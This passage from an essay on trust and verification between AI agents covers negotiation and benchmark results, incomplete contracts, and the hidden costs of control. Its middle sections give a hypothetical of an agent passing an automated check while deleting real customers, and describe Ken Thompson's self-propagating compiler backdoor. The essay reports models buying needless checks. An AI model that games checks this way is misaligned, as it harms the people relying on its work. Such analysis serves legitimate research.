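| No scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Scores and advice | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Advice, with random scores | 55.5% | 33.5% |

Scores and advice together raised Grok's deal rate by 23 percentage points. Random scores with the same advice raised it by 10 points, which was not statistically significant, so the advice alone may have helped a little. Better scores do not seem to explain the improvement, because Grok still reached a deal in 61.5% of games when it was given the advice along with scores it had formed without advice. In groups with two hard bargainers, Grok gained less and Gemini showed no significant change.

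Many negotiations failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that was good enough for every honest agent. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in less than 1% of cases that the saboteur's vote made its own vote decisive. The merchants in the SPARC experiment likewise changed most when a note told them what to do about their damaged reputations.

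### What well-calibrated trust would be

An agent's trust is well calibrated if it relies on others when doing so has the best expected result, and otherwise checks or refuses. Suppose the buyer in the prepaid job can pay 5 to learn for certain whether a seller will deliver, and then pays the 100 only if the seller will. If the seller delivers with probability *p*, the buyer gains 140*p* − 100 on average by paying without checking and 40*p* − 5 by checking first.

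| Chance that the seller delivers | Pay without checking | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −86 | −1 | Refuse |
| 50% | −30 | 15 | Check |
| 80% | 12 | 27 | Check |
| 98% | 37 | 34 | Pay without checking |

The buyer should check when *p* is between 12.5% and 95%. Under the beta formula, a seller with no failures reaches 95% after 18 deliveries, and a seller with one failure reaches it after 37. If a check costs 30, it is never worthwhile, and the usual 71% threshold applies. The right amount of checking therefore depends on prices as well as the seller's record. Chen did not calculate it for the password game, so the results show which models checked less and earned more, but not whether any of them checked the right amount.

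Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios they had written, each with three successive decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The models received all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost, including its effect on later decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 57% to 82%, including GPT-6 Luna at 75%.

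The models often bought unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios where the best first step was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. More than half of the unnecessary checks would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the next decision. In another scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but every model except Sol bought it.

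These models did respond to evidence. Chu and Huang also gave them 36 pairs of scenarios that differed in the partner's history or in how the partner worked. Gemini and Sonnet changed their choice whenever, and only when, the best choice changed. But they sometimes chose too much protection in both scenarios of a pair. In one pair, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after a success and switch to one with performance incentives after a failure. Both models chose the incentive contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

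Sarker and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing evidence and using it well. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this pattern in three of the studies. In the password game, it kept checking its teammates but rarely volunteered an answer. In Magentic Marketplace, it contacted every business it was offered but favoured the first offer. In the negotiations, it identified the saboteur better than the other main model when using its own criteria, but it usually disregarded its scores when its vote was decisive.

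Claude Sonnet is less consistent across tasks. Version 4.6 cut its checking by more than half in the password game, while version 5 bought nearly every unnecessary check in Chu and Huang's test. The newer version may be more cautious, but the tasks also differ. In the password game, a teammate's good record was enough reason to skip a check, whereas in Chu and Huang's scenarios the model had to work out whether a check could change its next action. In Shi and colleagues' games, the same model could be completely honest in one game and break most of its promises in another. A principal should therefore test its agent on the kind of deal the agent will make, with realistic prices for checks and mistakes.

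## Whether verification can replace mutual understanding

Two agents have mutual understanding when each knows what the other is trying to achieve and how it would handle an unforeseen case. They do not have to like each other or want the same thing. Chess opponents, for example, usually understand each other well, although each wants the other to lose.

Agents can share a goal without understanding each other. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues tested agents on Hanabi, a card game in which the players earn a joint score and can give each other only limited hints. Agents scored about 24 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only about 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. Each group had developed its own conventions for what a hint meant.

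### The argument for replacement

If a buyer can check everything that matters to it, it may have no need to understand the seller. The argument has five premises.

1. To rely on another party, an agent needs only for that party to do what it agreed to do.
2. The parties can specify this act in advance.
3. They can observe whether it happened.
4. Failing to do it costs more than it gains.
5. They can rely on whoever or whatever does the checking.

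If all five are true, neither party needs to understand the other.

In a sealed-bid auction, all five conditions can hold. The agreed act is to open a commitment, any computer can check the opening against the hash, and a large enough deposit makes refusing unprofitable. In a second-price auction, bidders don't have to guess what their rivals want, because bidding their own valuation is best whatever the others do. An atomic swap also meets the conditions if both blockchains work and a deposit removes the gain from backing out.

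A buyer may even prefer not to be understood, because a seller that learns the prepaid job is worth 140 to the buyer can hold out for a price close to 140. Sealed bids let the parties trade without revealing how much they value the job.

### When the brief is ambiguous

Suppose the prepaid job is to remove duplicates from a customer list. The parties agree that the seller has delivered if a program finds no two rows with the same name and address. The list turns out to contain many parents and children who share both. Deleting one of each pair passes the check but removes real customers, leaving a list worth only 30 to the buyer. Labelling each pair "senior" and "junior" also passes, but costs the seller 10 more.

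| What the seller does | Passes the check | Seller's net | Buyer's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes one of each pair | Yes | 40 | −70 |
| Keeps and labels both | Yes | 30 | 40 |

Either way, the seller gets its deposit back and can prove that the list passes. Allen and colleagues distinguish what a user intends from the program meant to carry it out. Trusted hardware and proofs can show that the program ran correctly, but not that it was the right program for the user's purpose.

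Economists call an agreement incomplete if it does not say what each party owes in every possible situation. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that the parties may be unable to describe situations precisely enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer would not expect to pay for rotten peas, and the seller would not expect to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop.

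Leaving gaps in a contract can also be sensible. Suppose a thousand different surprises could each reduce the buyer's net from 40 to −70, and each has a 0.1% chance of happening. A clause covering one of them saves the buyer 0.11 on average, so it isn't worth writing if it costs 0.2. But without any of these clauses, there is a 63% chance that at least one surprise will occur. If the seller always takes the cheapest reading the contract permits, the buyer's average net is about −30.

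Language models may make such clauses much cheaper. At 0.01 each, all thousand would cost 10 and be well worth having. But a model can write clauses only for the surprises it identifies, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that complex contracts can lead to more disputes and more mistakes by courts.

The parties could instead renegotiate when they discover the problem. Keeping both customers in each pair raises the joint result from −30 to 70. If the parties split this gain of 100 equally, the buyer pays 60 more and still loses 20 on the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one. Here the seller is in a strong position because the original contract entitles it to 100 for a nearly useless list.

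A better contract might let the buyer decide any unforeseen case, as long as its decision adds no more than 20 to the seller's costs. The buyer would then get the labelled list for the original price. This replaces some understanding with a rule about who decides, but the seller must still notice when to ask. An agent that knows only the agreed check has no reason to think deleting the rows is a problem.

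### Customs and judges that fill the gaps

People manage with incomplete contracts partly because customs and courts supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. If someone puts a vase in the way, a robot with no other reward will knock it over. The worker will walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects that if she broke it she would have to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed.

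Strangers can rely on a judge instead of knowing each other's minds. If both can predict how the judge would treat a broken vase, they can leave the vase out of their contract. But they then have to understand the judge, and the judge has to understand what people in their position normally expect, and a mechanical check cannot supply that understanding.

A programmer can't simply add a rule against breaking things either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or that the patients might regard the vase as sacred. They think building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Language models have learned a good deal about human customs from their training text, so they would probably ask before deleting the record of a customer's son. It is less clear what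 customs apply between two agents, or whether both would expect the same ones.

### Acts that nobody can measure

Some buyers cannot specify in advance what they want an agent to do. A company that hires an agent to find out why its sales are falling is paying for judgement, and it would not need the agent if it could list the right steps. It can check that the agent examined the sales data, but it relies on the agent to recognise what is relevant.

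Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure can also make the rest worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who suggested that a fixed salary may be better for teachers than pay based on test scores, because teachers paid by scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones.

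In the customer-list job, a bonus for each deleted row would give the seller a reason to delete even more real customers. The buyer may do better with a weaker incentive, even though a program could count the deletions perfectly. Any agent that pursues its reward would respond the same way, whether or not it has human feelings.

### Who checks the checker

A buyer that relies on a proof also relies on the software that checks it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how hard it can be to detect tampering in software. He altered a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run, so that it secretly added a back door to a login program. The altered compiler made the same change to any new version of itself, so someone who read the source code of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong.

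David Wheeler later developed a test for this attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code, unless the unrelated compiler has the same hidden flaw. The tester still has to trust something, but an attacker now has to corrupt two independent compilers instead of one.

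*Trust in blockchain-based systems* argues that any system meant to produce trust, such as an online reputation system, raises the question of whether it can itself be trusted. A defender of verification can accept this and reply that buyers are better off trusting a few things that experts watch closely than thousands of unknown sellers.

This reply fits processor manufacturers better than it fits public blockchains. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020) argue in *Blockchain as a confidence machine* that a blockchain spreads a low level of trust over many operators. Users often don't know these operators but have to trust them not to collude. They call the technology a "confidence machine", drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. A person who knowingly takes a chance on a used car trusts the dealer, while someone who never considers that things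 could go wrong has confidence.

A shared verifier can greatly reduce average losses but make rare losses much larger. Suppose 1,000 buyers each pay 100 in advance every round, and sellers cheat 5% of the time. Together, the buyers lose an average of 5,000 per round. Now suppose a verifier stops this cheating but has a 0.1% chance of failing in any round, and every buyer loses their 100 when it fails. The average loss falls to 100 per round, but a single failure costs the buyers 100,000. An attacker also has more to gain from breaking the verifier as more buyers use it, so its chance of failing may rise above 0.1%.

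The people who run a verifier must also deal with events that its rules did not anticipate. De Filippi and colleagues warn that a blockchain's governance can weaken confidence in it, particularly in emergencies. After the DAO theft, for example, Ethereum's users had to decide whether to let the code's result stand or return the money. The agreement among the people who run a blockchain is itself an incomplete contract, so anyone who depends on the blockchain needs some idea of how those people would handle an unforeseen case.

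### Whether control damages goodwill

Controls may also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave each worker 120 points and let them choose how many to give up. The employer received twice that number and could set a minimum before the worker chose. When employers could require at least 10 points, workers gave up about 23 on average if the employer didn't impose the minimum and about 17.5 if it did. Most workers who reacted badly to the requirement said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

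Control did not always reduce employers' earnings, because a high enough minimum makes selfish workers do more. In a 2012 paper, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the treatments with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 subjects in all. They found similar hidden costs of control, but these were usually smaller than its benefits.

How the parties arrive at a control also seems to matter. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that when people had an informal agreement to cooperate, a minimum that both accepted often did not reduce effort. In another experiment, the reduction in effort disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides.

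Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine for lateness. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the staff and began to treat it as a service they could buy.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) also suggested that parents, who had not known how a centre might respond to lateness, learned from the fine that the response would be mild. A software agent could draw the same conclusion. Suppose a seller would save 8 by delivering late but fears losing the buyer's future business. If the buyer then offers a contract whose only penalty for lateness is a fee of 5, the seller may decide that delivering late is worthwhile.

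Yamagishi's theory that lasting relationships provide assurance but reduce trust in strangers may also apply partly to software. An agent that trades only under escrow never finds out which sellers would deliver without it, so its records are a poor guide if it later has to trade without escrow. The agent's problem, however, is a lack of evidence rather than a loss of goodwill.

### Contracts and trust between firms

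Stewart Macaulay reported in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) that firms often avoided using their own contracts. He interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin. Firms usually agreed clearly on what they were buying and at what price, but often left out what would happen if something went wrong. One packaging manufacturer found that about 60 to 75% of its orders lacked an agreement on the terms of sale, because the buyer's printed form contradicted its own.

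The parties usually settled problems by telephone, without mentioning the contract or threatening to sue. Some thought insisting on detailed terms would signal distrust and turn a cooperative venture into a contest. But the parties still planned carefully when they thought it worth the trouble, such as when a failure could be very expensive.

The customer-list job shows why this can work. A seller that wants the buyer's future business can afford to spend the extra 10 on labelling if *d* is at least 0.25, even if every later job is just as awkward. This threshold is well below the 0.6 needed to stop the seller from keeping the whole 100. Commercial self-interest can therefore resolve many small ambiguities, provided the seller understands what the buyer would want.

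Later interviews with innovative firms found that they also relied on informal enforcement, but made more use of contracts, which they customised, consulted when problems arose and often amended. The sample was small, as Macaulay's was.

In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) used survey data on information services and found that managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to rely more on cooperation and trust. They concluded that the two together improved performance. The contracts made expectations explicit, while trust helped with whatever the contracts left out. Surveys like this cannot easily rule out other explanations. For example, difficult projects may need both more detailed contracts and closer cooperation. Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions.

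Some of the conflict may arise because contracts and trust sometimes protect against the same failure and sometimes against different ones. A deposit that guarantees delivery adds only 2.8 to the buyer's average gain if the seller already delivers 98% of the time, but 70 if the seller delivers half the time. The deposit and the seller's honesty are therefore substitutes.

Understanding and deposits are complements because they protect against different failures. Suppose one job in five contains an ambiguity like the one in the customer list. Understanding the buyer's purpose then adds 22 to the buyer's average gain if the seller always delivers, but only 11 if the seller delivers half the time, so guaranteeing delivery makes understanding more valuable.

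### Cooperation among artificial agents

Resentment of control depends on psychology that software may not have. Language models learn from text in which people resent distrust, so they might imitate that resentment, but researchers do not seem to have repeated Kosfeld and Falk's experiment with them. The sellers in TruthMarketTwin chose whether to offer warrants, so TruthMarketTwin did not test how sellers would react if a buyer imposed one.

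Researchers who study cooperation among AI systems disagree more about how much other tools can do without understanding than about whether understanding is useful. In a 2020 research agenda, Allan Dafoe and colleagues listed understanding as one of four foundations of cooperation, along with communication, commitment and institutions. They also warned that abilities that help agents cooperate can help them deceive or coerce others.

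Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld emphasised in 2023 that AI agents may have options that people lack, including reading or simulating one another. This supports the case for replacing mutual understanding with verification, since programs in a program equilibrium can cooperate without any information about each other's purposes. But someone must first decide which actions count as cooperating. Two agents could prove that they will both "deliver" and still disagree about whether a list that leaves out the children counts as a delivery.

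In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues simulated drivers controlled by language models, some trained on American road conventions and others on Indian ones. The drivers often failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle because they had learned to pull over to different sides. No driver had a reason to cheat, so a penalty for cheating would not have helped. A shared rule about which side to use would have helped if someone had foreseen the situation.

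In the vision paper *Trustworthy Agent Network*, Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026) include "semantic misalignment", roughly a mismatch in what agents take things to mean, among the weaknesses of agent networks. They propose a framework and argue that designers must build trustworthiness into such networks from the start instead of adding it to existing protocols.

A buyer can partly check a seller's understanding before paying. It could describe 20 awkward cases, ask the seller how it would handle each, and compare the answers with its own. If they agree on 18, the chance of agreement on the next case is 86% by the beta formula. If the seller then does what it said, the buyer in the example with a thousand possible surprises would gain about 30 on average instead of losing 30. But the buyer can test only cases it has thought of, and the seller may interpret the others differently.
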